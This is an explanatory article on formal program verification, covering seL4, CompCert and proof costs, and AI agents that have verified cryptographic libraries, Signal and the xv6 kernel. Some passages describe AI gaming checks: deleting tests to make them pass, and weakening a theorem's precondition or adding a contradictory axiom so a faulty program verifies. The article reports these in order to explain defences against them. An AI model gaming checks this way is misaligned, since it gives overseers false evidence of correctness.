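# Formally verified software at scale, and whether formal methods can guarantee AI alignment

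## What does it mean to prove that a program is correct?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a computer program does what a written description requires. Testing covers only the inputs someone tries, while a proof covers every input the description allows. Researchers have been building tools for this since the 1960s, but the proofs took so much expert labour that only a few fairly small programs were ever verified. Since 2025, AI systems have been writing such proofs, which has reduced the labour. It is now a practical question whether the large programs that everybody depends on, such as operating systems and compilers, could be verified too. A harder question is whether the same methods could guarantee anything about how AI systems themselves behave.

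A proof of correctness shows that a program's implementation meets its specification. The implementation is the code or machine instructions that run. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must or must not do. "Sort the list" is too vague to be a specification. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a library of verified algorithms, specifies that a sorting program's output must be in order and must be a rearrangement of the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

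People write specifications and proofs in software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. A small program within it, called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. It therefore doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann writes that a language model may produce nonsense, but the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

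Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Checking is routine, but in the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof exists. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces proof assistants back to Automath, a system the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn built in 1967, in which a person supplies the argument and a small trusted program checks it.

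A proof also depends on a trusted base of things taken for granted: the checker, the model of the hardware, the stated assumptions and usually the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. For seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known proofs, *What the Proofs Assume* lists working hardware, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines that run at start-up, among other things. The proof assistant Lean has a command that prints the axioms any theorem depends on, so an unfinished step shows up as an extra axiom. No checker can confirm that the right statement was proved. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a page in the Lean Language Reference, says Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

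### The form of a guarantee

Each of these guarantees means that if the assumptions hold, a particular property holds on every allowed input. C. A. R. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation P {Q} R for "if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes". P is the precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and R is the postcondition. A carelessly written P can make the guarantee meaningless, because if no input satisfies P, then P {Q} R is true of every program.

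Hoare's paper also shows how a short proof can cover a loop that runs any number of times. To divide x by y using only subtraction, set a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0; then, as long as y ≤ r, subtract y from r and add 1 to q. At the start, x = r + y·q, because r equals x and q is 0. Each pass takes y away from r and adds y to y·q, so the equation stays true. When the loop ends, the equation still holds and r is smaller than y, which is what division with remainder means. A fact that stays true after every pass is called a loop invariant, and finding the right one is a large part of the work in most program proofs.

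If y = 0, the loop subtracts zero forever. Hoare's guarantee is still true, because it covers only runs that finish. Proving that a program finishes takes a separate argument, usually that some whole number gets smaller on every pass through the loop and cannot fall below zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a function should return the average of two 32-bit signed integers a and b, rounded down. The largest such integer is M = 2³¹ − 1, a little over two billion. The precondition is 0 ≤ a ≤ b.

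The obvious implementation is (a+b)/2, which is right for the integers of mathematics. On a real machine, set a = b = 2³⁰. The sum is 2³¹, one more than M, and in a language such as Java it wraps round to −2³¹. The function returns −2³⁰ where the answer should be 2³⁰. Programmers call this an overflow. The formula a+(b−a)/2 avoids it, and the proof takes three steps:

1. The difference b−a fits in 32 bits. Since 0 ≤ a ≤ b, it lies between 0 and b, and b is at most M.
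2. The final sum fits too. Halving b−a and rounding down gives a number h between 0 and b−a, so a+h lies between a and b.
3. The value is right. Because a is a whole number, it can go inside the rounding: a + ⌊(b−a)/2⌋ = ⌊a + (b−a)/2⌋ = ⌊(a+b)/2⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

About 2⁶¹ pairs satisfy the precondition, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 73 years. With 64-bit integers, the same three steps work once M has its new value, but exhaustive testing would take more than 10²¹ years.

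Binary search, the standard way to look something up in a sorted list, computes a midpoint at each step. In *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct and then tested it. Joshua Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's program contained the same overflow in its midpoint calculation. So did the version Bloch had written for Java's standard library, where the fault remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bentley had described the faulty line as setting m to the average of l and u, rounded down, which is true of mathematical integers but not of machine integers when l + u overflows. A proof that uses the wrong model of the machine would therefore accept the faulty program.

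Half of all allowed pairs overflow, so testing random values of a and b would have exposed the fault within a few tries. But programmers tested binary search on lists of realistic length, and the sum overflows only when a list has about a billion entries or more. Bloch had to correct even the suggested fix for C in 2008, because it relied on a sum whose overflow the C standard leaves undefined.

Hoare saw the difficulty in 1969 and listed three things a machine might do on overflow: stop, stay at the largest number M, or wrap round. When (a+b)/2 is computed with a = b = 2³⁰, wrapping gives a wildly wrong answer, and staying at M gives an answer one too small. If the machine stops, the run never finishes, so the faulty program still satisfies P {Q} R. Hoare concluded that a program that depends on one of these treatments should state it as an explicit precondition.

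Verus, a modern verifier for the programming language Rust, uses unbounded integers in specifications and fixed-size integers in running code, and it requires a proof that the running code never overflows. The postcondition for the average can therefore be m == (a + b) / 2, even though running code that uses this formula can overflow when it adds a and b.

### Which property?

A buyer learns little from the word "verified" without knowing which property was proved. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk about seL4, June Andronick sorts claims on two scales, the strength of the property and how close the model is to the real machine. Four properties on the strength scale matter most here.

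The weakest property is that the program never crashes, for example by dividing by zero. The next is memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes memory it should not. In the midpoint fault, a negative midpoint sends the program to a position before the start of the list. Java checks the position and stops the program, so the program crashes but remains memory-safe. C does not check, so the program continues with whatever is stored at that address. Memory safety ranks higher because violating it can give an attacker control of the machine, whereas a crash only stops the program.

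A program is functionally correct if it computes exactly what its specification requires on every allowed input. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, the kernel's proof of functional correctness also rules out buffer overflows (writes past the end of a block of memory), arithmetic overflows and several other common errors, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

Confidentiality between users means that one user cannot learn another's information without authorisation. A single run of a program can reveal a crash, but it cannot show that a secret stayed secret. Bernd Finkbeiner (2025) explains in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that such requirements concern the relation between several runs. One version, observational determinism, requires that an observer see the same output throughout any two runs with the same public input, even if the secrets differ.

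A functionally correct program can still leak secrets. Suppose a specification requires a fresh identifier, meaning any number the system has not yet issued. A program that builds its identifiers from another user's password can meet that specification. The specification has to exclude the leak, and someone has to prove that it does. Even then, the proof covers only the channels in the model. The confidentiality proof for seL4 leaves out timing, so it does not rule out an attacker learning something by measuring how long an operation takes.

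### Three ways to get a proof

With a proof assistant, a person or an AI system supplies the argument, and the assistant's kernel checks it. This method can handle almost any property that can be stated mathematically, and its trusted base is small. It takes work, however, because the author has to supply whatever parts of the proof the assistant's automation cannot find.

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus shift much of that work to a machine. The programmer annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. The tool turns these annotations into logical formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to an automatic solver, commonly Z3. If the formulas are true, the code meets its annotations. For the faulty average, one condition is that 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ M implies a+b ≤ M, which a solver can refute with a counterexample such as a = b = 2³⁰. Verus keeps the formulas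 small by checking each function separately, relying only on the stated conditions of the functions it calls.

A solver can fail on a true formula, and then the programmer has to add hints or intermediate steps. Verus programmers usually have to set out proofs by induction themselves. The solver also becomes part of the trusted base, and it is a far larger program than a proof assistant's kernel. The seL4 team uses Z3 for part of its work, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that Z3 does not give the same level of assurance as Isabelle.

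Bounded checking requires the least work from the programmer. The tool unrolls every loop up to a fixed number of passes, turns the result into one large formula, and has a solver search for an input that breaks the property. If none exists, the result is a bounded proof, which covers all inputs or runs up to the stated size but nothing beyond it. This is much stronger than fuzzing, which automatically tests a program on very many generated inputs but still covers only some of the possible ones.

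*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a bounded checker for Rust developed at Amazon, shows the trade-offs in verifying a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. The function's loop runs at most 93 times, so a bound of 94 would cover every possible input, but the check did not finish within an hour. When the team added a loop invariant, the check needed no bound and took 0.54 seconds. But the solver could not prove the natural postcondition, that the result divides both inputs, so the team settled for proving that the result is greater than zero, which would also be true of a function that always returned 1.

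The distinctions between kinds of verification tools are becoming less clear. Kani is no longer a purely bounded checker when it uses a loop invariant. In a design by Barrett and colleagues, a tool generates verification conditions from ordinary code, as Dafny does, but states them as theorems in Lean.

### Neural networks and alignment

A neural network is a long calculation whose behaviour comes from numbers that no person chose. It turns its input into a list of numbers and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function such as replacing negative results with zero. During training, a computer adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs on example data come closer to the desired ones. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights or more. The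 code that carries out the arithmetic is ordinary software and can have a specification like any other.

Alignment means that an AI system reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. If a programmer asks an AI system to make a program pass its tests, a misaligned system might delete the tests. The definition covers untested situations, as a proof does. But R in P {Q} R must be a statement in a formal language, and "what its developers or users intend" is not one.

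## What did verified software cost when people wrote the proofs?

Ordinary programs can have a formal specification, so for them the obstacle was the work of writing the proofs. In the late 1970s a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out to verify a secure Unix kernel, the part of the operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. The team spent five person-years (a person-year is one person's work for a year) and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*). The simplifications needed for the proofs also made the kernel about ten times slower. The first finished proof of a kernel's code, in 1989, covered 320 lines of assembly for a highly idealised system.

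### seL4

In July 2009 Klein's group in Sydney finished a proof for seL4, a kernel fit for real use. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. It is so small because it is a microkernel, which leaves jobs such as running the printer or network card to ordinary programs outside it.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, defines what each request to the kernel does. The executable specification, 13,000 lines, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code. For example, the abstract specification allows the kernel to run any ready program next, the executable specification sets a priority-based rule for choosing one, and the C code implements that rule. The team proved that each description refines the previous one, meaning that the previous one allows everything the new one can do.

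So the C code does only what the abstract specification permits. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, every request to it finishes, and no malformed or malicious request can subvert it. The group later proved that the kernel enforces integrity (nobody changes data without permission) and confidentiality, and that the compiled machine code matches the C. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes all this work. By then, the proofs and specifications had grown from 200,000 lines to 480,000.

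The 2009 proof took about 20 person-years. Several people worked at once, and the main project ran from April 2005 to July 2009, though some press reports treat the person-years as calendar years. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took another 2.2 person-years. The figure of 200,000 lines includes libraries and machine-generated proofs. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post that criticizes careless use of these numbers, puts the hand-written part at 165,000 lines.

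### Where the effort went

Of the 11 person-years, 8 went into connecting the abstract specification to the executable one, and 3 into connecting the executable specification to the C code. About 80% of those 8 person-years went into invariants. These resemble the loop invariants in Hoare's division example, but they describe the whole kernel's data and must hold before and after every request. The team proved more than 150 of them.

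Proving an invariant about one data structure can involve all the code. Suppose the kernel keeps a list in which each entry points to its neighbours on both sides. A proof that the pointers always agree has to cover the functions that edit the list and any other function that writes to memory, since those might damage the list by accident.

The costliest invariants justified shortcuts. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must make sure that nothing still refers to the block's old contents. Searching the whole memory would be slow, so in some cases seL4 makes one quick comparison of pointers instead. Programs in seL4 act through capabilities, which are tokens that authorise the use of an object, and the kernel records which capability came from which. The argument that one comparison is enough goes roughly like this:

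1. Every live object, meaning one that refers to other objects, has a capability pointing to it somewhere.
2. Any capability for an object inside a block descends from the capability for that block.
3. So if the block's capability has no descendants, which the quick comparison reveals, the block contains no live object.
4. References in seL4 run in both directions. An object that refers to nothing therefore has nothing referring to it, and the kernel can safely reuse the memory.

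The team then had to prove that every operation in the kernel preserves each of these facts.

Pointers caused trouble mainly because they made such accidents possible. The team also had to prove that each pointer was valid wherever the code used it, but Klein and colleagues found those proofs typically easy. They made the code more manageable by banning some common C features, such as calling a function through a pointer.

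The designers mostly avoided concurrency, where several activities overlap in time. The proof covers a single processor. Even on one processor, a device can interrupt the kernel halfway through an operation, leaving a half-finished state that must be fit for whatever runs next. The designers therefore kept interrupts mostly switched off and had the kernel check for them at a few chosen points. This made the kernel slower to respond. In 2014 the group could guarantee a response to an interrupt within 481 microseconds, about ten times longer than they thought achievable. They accepted the delay because adding more checking points would have required more invariants.

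### CompCert

A proof about C code does not cover the machine code unless someone also accounts for the compiler. Xavier Leroy of the French research institute INRIA did this with CompCert, a C compiler. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, he describes its proved property as semantic preservation, which means that the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes, so safety properties proved for the source also hold for the executable. The theorem covers every program that CompCert compiles successfully. A compiler that rejected all programs would also satisfy it, so the evidence that CompCert is useful comes from its users, who include the aircraft maker Airbus. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, call it the first commercially available optimising compiler with such a proof.

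CompCert took less work than seL4. An early version took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The totals had grown to 4 person-years and 50,000 lines by the time of Leroy's (2011) talk *Verifying a compiler*, and to about 6 person-years and 100,000 lines by 2018, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. The line counts include the compiler itself, which Leroy wrote inside the proof assistant, so a proof-to-code ratio based on them would not be comparable with seL4's.

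The two projects produced proofs at similar rates. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and CompCert's figures work out to between 12,500 and 17,000 lines, though with a different proof assistant and a very different program. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found that effort increases linearly with lines of proof, both for projects and for individuals. So the effort needed to verify a larger program by hand depends mostly on how long its proof would be.

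### What a million lines would cost

The simplest estimate assumes that the length of the proof grows in proportion to the code. seL4 took 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 to one, and 8,700 lines in 20 person-years is 435 lines per person-year. At that rate a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. The answer changes a good deal with what one counts:

| Effort counted | Person-years for seL4 | Lines of C per person-year | Person-years for a million lines |
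| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All proof work | 20 | 435 | 2,300 |
| Without the reusable tools | 11 | 790 | 1,260 |
| The team's estimate for a second, similar kernel | 6 | 1,450 | 690 |

Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 at $362 per line, including design and coding. At that rate, a million lines would cost about $360 million. Linux has tens of millions of lines, and at 2.3 person-years per thousand lines, every ten million would take 23,000 person-years.

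All of these figures are probably too low for a program like Linux. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 proved statements from seL4 and two other projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. They measured a statement's size by counting the distinct defined concepts needed to write it down, including the concepts those depend on, and a proof's length by counting all its lines, including those of supporting results. Proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size.

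*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) gives an informal reason. If n properties must hold across k lines of code, someone has to check each property against each line, which takes about n × k steps. Larger programs usually have more lines and more properties, so the number of steps grows faster than the number of lines.

In the proof of seL4's abstract invariants, proof length grew steeply with the size of the statement. The fitted curve gives 0.0258x² − 8.18x + 395 lines of proof for a statement of size x. The main theorem has x = 1,292, for which the curve gives about 32,900 lines; the real proof has 32,214. Doubling x gives about 151,000 lines, 4.6 times as many, although that goes beyond the data.

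The fit is looser in other sets of proofs. Across all six, statement size accounted for between 15% and 85% of the variation in proof length. The set with the weakest fit contained many statements that mentioned large definitions their proofs never used. After Matichuk and colleagues stopped counting unused definitions, the range became 69% to 94%. But nobody knows which definitions a proof will use until it is finished, so the better measure explains the length of past proofs without predicting the length of new ones. All the data come from one proof assistant, Isabelle.

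Applying the result to code requires knowing how code size relates to specification size. In *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues found that within seL4, larger pieces of code have larger specifications. If the two grow in proportion, a million-line program is 115 times the size of seL4 and its proof takes 115² times as much work, or about 260,000 person-years. AI systems that write proofs lower the cost of each line of proof, but the total still grows with the square of the program's size.

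Dividing the program into independent parts would reduce the effort. Suppose verifying a specification of size S takes c·S² person-years. If the program is split into k equal modules, each takes c·(S/k)², for a total of c·S²/k. With 115 modules the size of seL4, the estimate falls from 260,000 person-years to 2,300. The straight-line estimate therefore amounts to assuming that a million-line program can be divided into 115 modules, each as self-contained as seL4. Smaller modules would reduce the total further under this formula, but in practice the specifications of the parts add up to more than the specification of the whole, and someone must prove that the parts work together.

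How well a program divides into separate parts therefore matters more than its length. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* argues that seL4 hardly divides, because almost everything in a microkernel connects to everything else. CompCert divides better because it translates programs in a series of separate steps, such as choosing instructions and laying out memory.

Cryptographic code may be the most favourable case for verification, because a cipher has a short mathematical definition and touches little outside its own working memory. Researchers verified a library of cryptographic functions, HACL*, in the language F*, whose verifier, like Dafny's, uses the solver Z3. They proved that the code is memory-safe and functionally correct, and that neither the path it takes nor the memory it reads depends on a secret, which rules out one kind of timing leak. Mozilla began shipping code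 from HACL* in its Firefox browser in 2017.

Automatic verifiers also reduce the proof work for some systems. Ironclad, a set of programs verified in Dafny, has 33,000 lines of proof for 7,000 lines of code, while seL4 has 165,000 for about the same amount of code. But Ironclad's specification is also smaller, and according to the blog post, such ratios mean very little unless the specifications are equally demanding. For example, a proof that a sorting program returns a list in order is much shorter than a proof that the same program also returns the right numbers.

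### What the money bought

The seL4 proofs exposed errors that testing and use had missed. Before the team verified the C code, tests and student projects had uncovered 16 defects in it, and the verification uncovered another 144. Most were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half because of errors in the design or algorithms.

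Verified code had been slow at UCLA, but it no longer had to be. By 2014 the verified kernel passed a message between two programs in 227 processor cycles, while a comparable unverified kernel that used hand-written assembly code for this took 206.

The first proof also reduced the work for later ones. Because the C code does only what the abstract specification allows, the team could prove integrity for the specification, which is much simpler, and the result carried over to the code. This took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of their estimate for a direct proof. Confidentiality does not carry over so easily and took about 41 person-months, partly because the specification had to change first.

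Whether all this was expensive depends on the alternative. A standard estimate for writing a kernel like seL4 without any proof is 4 person-years, against nearly 23 for the verified one. Makers of high-security systems, however, already pay for certification. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security, the rule of thumb for the second-highest level was $1,000 per line, almost three times what seL4 cost, and that level demands no proof about the code. (The 2009 paper printed $10,000 by mistake, and its authors corrected the figure in 2014.)

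The best-known test of the investment came from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. A drone running seL4 withstood six weeks of sustained attack by a red team, a group of experts hired to break in. Barrett and colleagues report that it became known as the "most secure drone in the world". The test is good evidence that a verified kernel can hold up under skilled attack, but it involved the whole drone, so the result cannot be credited to the kernel's proof alone. Few companies followed suit, and Barrett and colleagues consider costs like seL4's difficult to justify in most commercial settings.

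## What have AI systems proved about real programs?

AI agents (language models that can run tools and act on the results) now do much of the proof-writing that made seL4 so expensive. By the end of 2026, agents had written proofs about a multi-core operating-system kernel, the library that encrypts Signal messages, and functions in 123 open-source libraries, although people still decided what to prove.

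### How an agent finds a proof

The agent works in a loop with a proof assistant. Take the safe formula for an average, a+(b−a)/2, with the precondition 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ M, where M is the largest 32-bit integer:

1. Someone fixes the theorem: on every allowed input, no step overflows and the result is the average rounded down.
2. The agent writes a proof, perhaps a single command that calls the assistant's automatic arithmetic.
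3. The assistant runs the proof and returns every goal that remains unproved, along with the known facts. One such goal might be a+(b−a)/2 ≤ M.
4. The agent adds an intermediate step, such as (b−a)/2 ≤ b−a, and runs the proof again.
5. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the whole proof.

A false step only wastes time. If the agent relies on (b−a)/2 ≤ a, which fails for a = 0 and b = 10, the proof assistant cannot derive it and the goal stays unproved.

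An agent that has to verify the faulty formula (a+b)/2 could change the theorem by adding the precondition a+b ≤ M, which excludes exactly the inputs on which the program fails. Every step of the new proof would be valid. The agent could also add an axiom that x+y ≤ M for all whole numbers x and y. Setting x = M and y = 1 gives M+1 ≤ M, a contradiction, which makes every statement provable.

So checking that a proof file compiles isn't enough. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, describes a stricter test that takes the intended theorems from a separate file and rejects any proof whose statements differ. This test is reliable only if every definition went through Lean's normal checks, which someone can bypass using Lean's own programming features. Slower tools such as Comparator guard against this.

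*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that agents "can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software". The project behind it protects the specifications and removes the automatic solver from the trusted base. The solver must supply a certificate for each answer, which a verified program checks, so an agent cannot pass verification by exploiting a bug in the solver.

### Dividing a large proof

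Large proofs need to be divided into a graph of smaller results, or lemmas, that many agents can work on at once. *lf-lean*, from the software verification company Theorem, measured how much this division matters. Agents translated all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original. More than 90% of the statements build on earlier ones, and the deepest depends on 61 others.

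When an agent tried to handle a statement together with all its dependencies, successes fell about threefold for each extra dependency. Nine dependencies would therefore cut successes by a factor of about 20,000, and in practice no agent succeeded with more than nine. Theorem instead gave each agent the verified versions of the earlier statements, so it had only one new statement to handle. The proof assistant checks that the pieces fit together.

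The agents then completed 1,237 statements on their own. The other 39 were blocked by six hard ones, which people solved in about 15 hours, and the agents did the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, about 350 times the human effort spent. That ratio excludes the work of building the system that set and graded the tasks, and it may not hold for most software, which is less tidy than a textbook.

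Any two true statements imply each other, so a grader that checked only for mutual implication would accept "true" as a translation of a true claim such as "my compiler is correct". Theorem therefore required the original and its translation to correspond part by part.

The same division of labour works on a much larger scale in mathematics. Anthropic's agents proved about 30,300 theorems in 11 days for the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and used 29,500 of them, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

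### A bottleneck in the proof assistants

Program proofs also involve much routine work that agents should not have to do, especially stepping through the code to generate verification conditions. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers said that this step had not scaled inside proof assistants, and that researchers had documented the same problem in Rocq.

Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a tiny program. It reads a number into b, copies it to a, and then, n times, doubles a and subtracts b. Since 2b − b = b, a should still equal b at the end. A person sees this at once, but with Lean's standard machinery the time to prove it grew faster than n.

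Long expressions are one danger. After one round a is (b+b)−b, and after two it is ((b+b)−b)+((b+b)−b)−b. If nothing simplifies it, the expression roughly doubles in length every round and contains about two billion copies of b after 30 rounds. A tool can avoid this by storing each repeated part once and referring back to it.

Lean's new framework, SymM, preserves this kind of sharing, applies rules more efficiently, and reuses work from earlier steps. On Erbsen's test, its time grew linearly with n, up to n = 1,000. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier inside Lean, had been about three times slower than Dafny. In preliminary results with SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks. Lean's kernel checks Velvet's proofs, so these results suggest that a verifier can have a small trusted base without being slower.

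### No crashes in 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The proofs start from fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed generated inputs to a library while a fuzzer watches for crashes. A harness already specifies which functions to call and what must not happen, so a tool can turn it mechanically into a theorem that the compiled program never crashes. An agent can then prove that theorem in Rocq. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes this method, called OSS-Verify.

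According to the news site RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic's model Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points, the places where a harness calls into a library. The proofs cover inputs up to a set size. They apply to machine instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which testers had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because those run quickly. Another bug could make a counter drop below zero during decompression, so that the program wrote outside its memory. Proof attempts are good at exposing such faults. If an agent cannot show that a counter is at least 1 before the program subtracts 1, either the proof needs another fact or some input makes the counter 0. Claude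 repaired faulty code itself and proved the repaired version.

Never crashing is the weakest property on Andronick's scale, and an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs in a model of Linux, and a proof about the RISC-V version of a library does not apply to the Intel or Arm version that most people run.

### SymCrypt

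Microsoft has proved functional correctness for some of the code in SymCrypt, the library that Windows and the Azure cloud use for encryption. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* presents complete proofs for SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The verified code already runs in preview versions of Windows.

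The programmers write ordinary Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean. Rust's rules ensure that while one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part can use it. Aeneas can therefore turn a function that changes an array in place into one that takes an array and returns a new one. This removes the pointer mistakes that made seL4's invariants so laborious to prove.

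The theorem for one step of ML-KEM is that if the input array represents a valid polynomial, the code returns the polynomial the published standard specifies. The team wrote the Lean version of the standard to follow the original line by line, so that cryptographers can compare the two, and ran the Lean version on official test data.

Microsoft's researchers first developed their verification method without AI. They then had AI agents write the proofs, lemmas, loop invariants and conditions on internal functions, as *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) explains. An agent can safely guess invariants because a wrong one only makes the proof fail. People review the formal version of the standard and the main theorems.

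Agents also repair proofs after programmers change the code, which matters for a library under active development. The Lean talk quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Microsoft's post reports a dramatic acceleration but gives no hours or line counts, so the size of the saving is unclear.

The proofs are about Aeneas's translation of the Rust code, so they depend on the correctness of Aeneas, the Rust compiler, and small hand-written descriptions of some special processor instructions.

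### Signal

Signal's protocol encrypts conversations in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about the compiled Arm code of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) calls them the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

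The proofs cover forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot read earlier messages. They also cover post-compromise security, which means that later messages become secret again once the attacker loses access, and authentication, which prevents an attacker from posing as either person in the conversation.

Researchers and AI models wrote the security goals in Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents also helped write a formal description of the processor, its memory and the way Linux runs a program. Other agents then worked on the proofs, and a gatekeeper accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification.

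The result is about 6.5 million lines of Lean, resting on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives a breakdown: 1.2 million lines of reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to show that the instructions carry it out. (The summary of DeepMind's own announcement, by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, has the lower figure of "over three million lines".)

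The protocol proofs use two models of an attacker. In the computational model, the attacker is any efficient program, and the theorem limits its chance of success as long as the underlying ciphers are hard to break. These proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. The symbolic model is simpler because it treats encryption as a box that only the right key can open, but it leaves out any weakness in the cipher itself. DeepMind used the symbolic model to prove that the initial key exchange stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer.

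EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers verified only a small command-line program linked with libsignal, for conversations between two people, and left out key generation. Libnanews' *Signal* points out that the theorems also assume the lowest-level cryptographic routines are correct. Microsoft has verified routines of this kind, but in a different library.

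DeepMind says that verifying part of the Signal protocol took four weeks and that the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. Most of the team's effort went into specifications. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the company has not disclosed the cost and that earlier verification of parts of Signal's code made the work quicker.

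The proofs revealed no new vulnerabilities. This could mean that the code was good or that the specification was too weak to catch anything, so the team put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions. The system proved that each faulty version violated a security theorem. That is reassuring, although two known bugs are a small sample.

### A whole operating system

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, slightly fewer than seL4, but is harder to verify in several ways. It runs on eight processor cores at once, accepts interrupts while kernel code is running, includes a file system, and was not designed with proof in mind.

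The theorem covers the whole machine from power-on. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the console can show only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in reply. This holds however the eight cores interleave their work, and even if the power fails at any moment. To prove it, the agents had to show that the kernel manages memory, disk, interrupts and processes correctly. The theorem applies to the compiled bytes, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

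MachCSL, the framework that Kaashoek and Zeldovich built for this, uses separation logic. In a proof in this logic, a piece of code "owns" certain memory addresses and can touch only those. Suppose two cores share a list of free memory blocks, protected by a lock:

1. While nobody holds the lock, the list belongs to the lock, together with an invariant, for example that every block in the list is unused.
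2. A core that acquires the lock receives ownership of the list and may assume the invariant.
3. The core can change the list, and may break the invariant for a moment.
4. To release the lock, it must restore the invariant and give the list back.

Code that doesn't hold the lock does not own the list, so it cannot change the list. A proof about the list therefore doesn't have to cover other code. In seL4, by contrast, a proof about one data structure could involve the whole kernel.

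The finished proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and took 102 days, including the time to build MachCSL. Claude wrote the proofs, but the two researchers planned the framework in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents are, in total, about three times as long as their paper.

They found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash the kernel. They also found a bug in the official formal description of RISC-V processors, which the proof assumes is correct, and another in the tool that translates that description into Lean.

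The theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything. A computer that froze at start-up would satisfy it, though Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 and saw that it does respond. Unlike the seL4 proofs, the xv6 proof does not guarantee that requests finish or that one process cannot learn another's data. It also assumes a stricter order of memory operations than the RISC-V standard requires, so it may not hold on every chip that meets the standard.

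### Smaller cases and benchmarks

Lean's developers describe a general-purpose AI system that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean without human help. The new version passed the library's tests, and the system proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, provided the data fit within the output limit. The theorem does not require compression to save space, so two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it.

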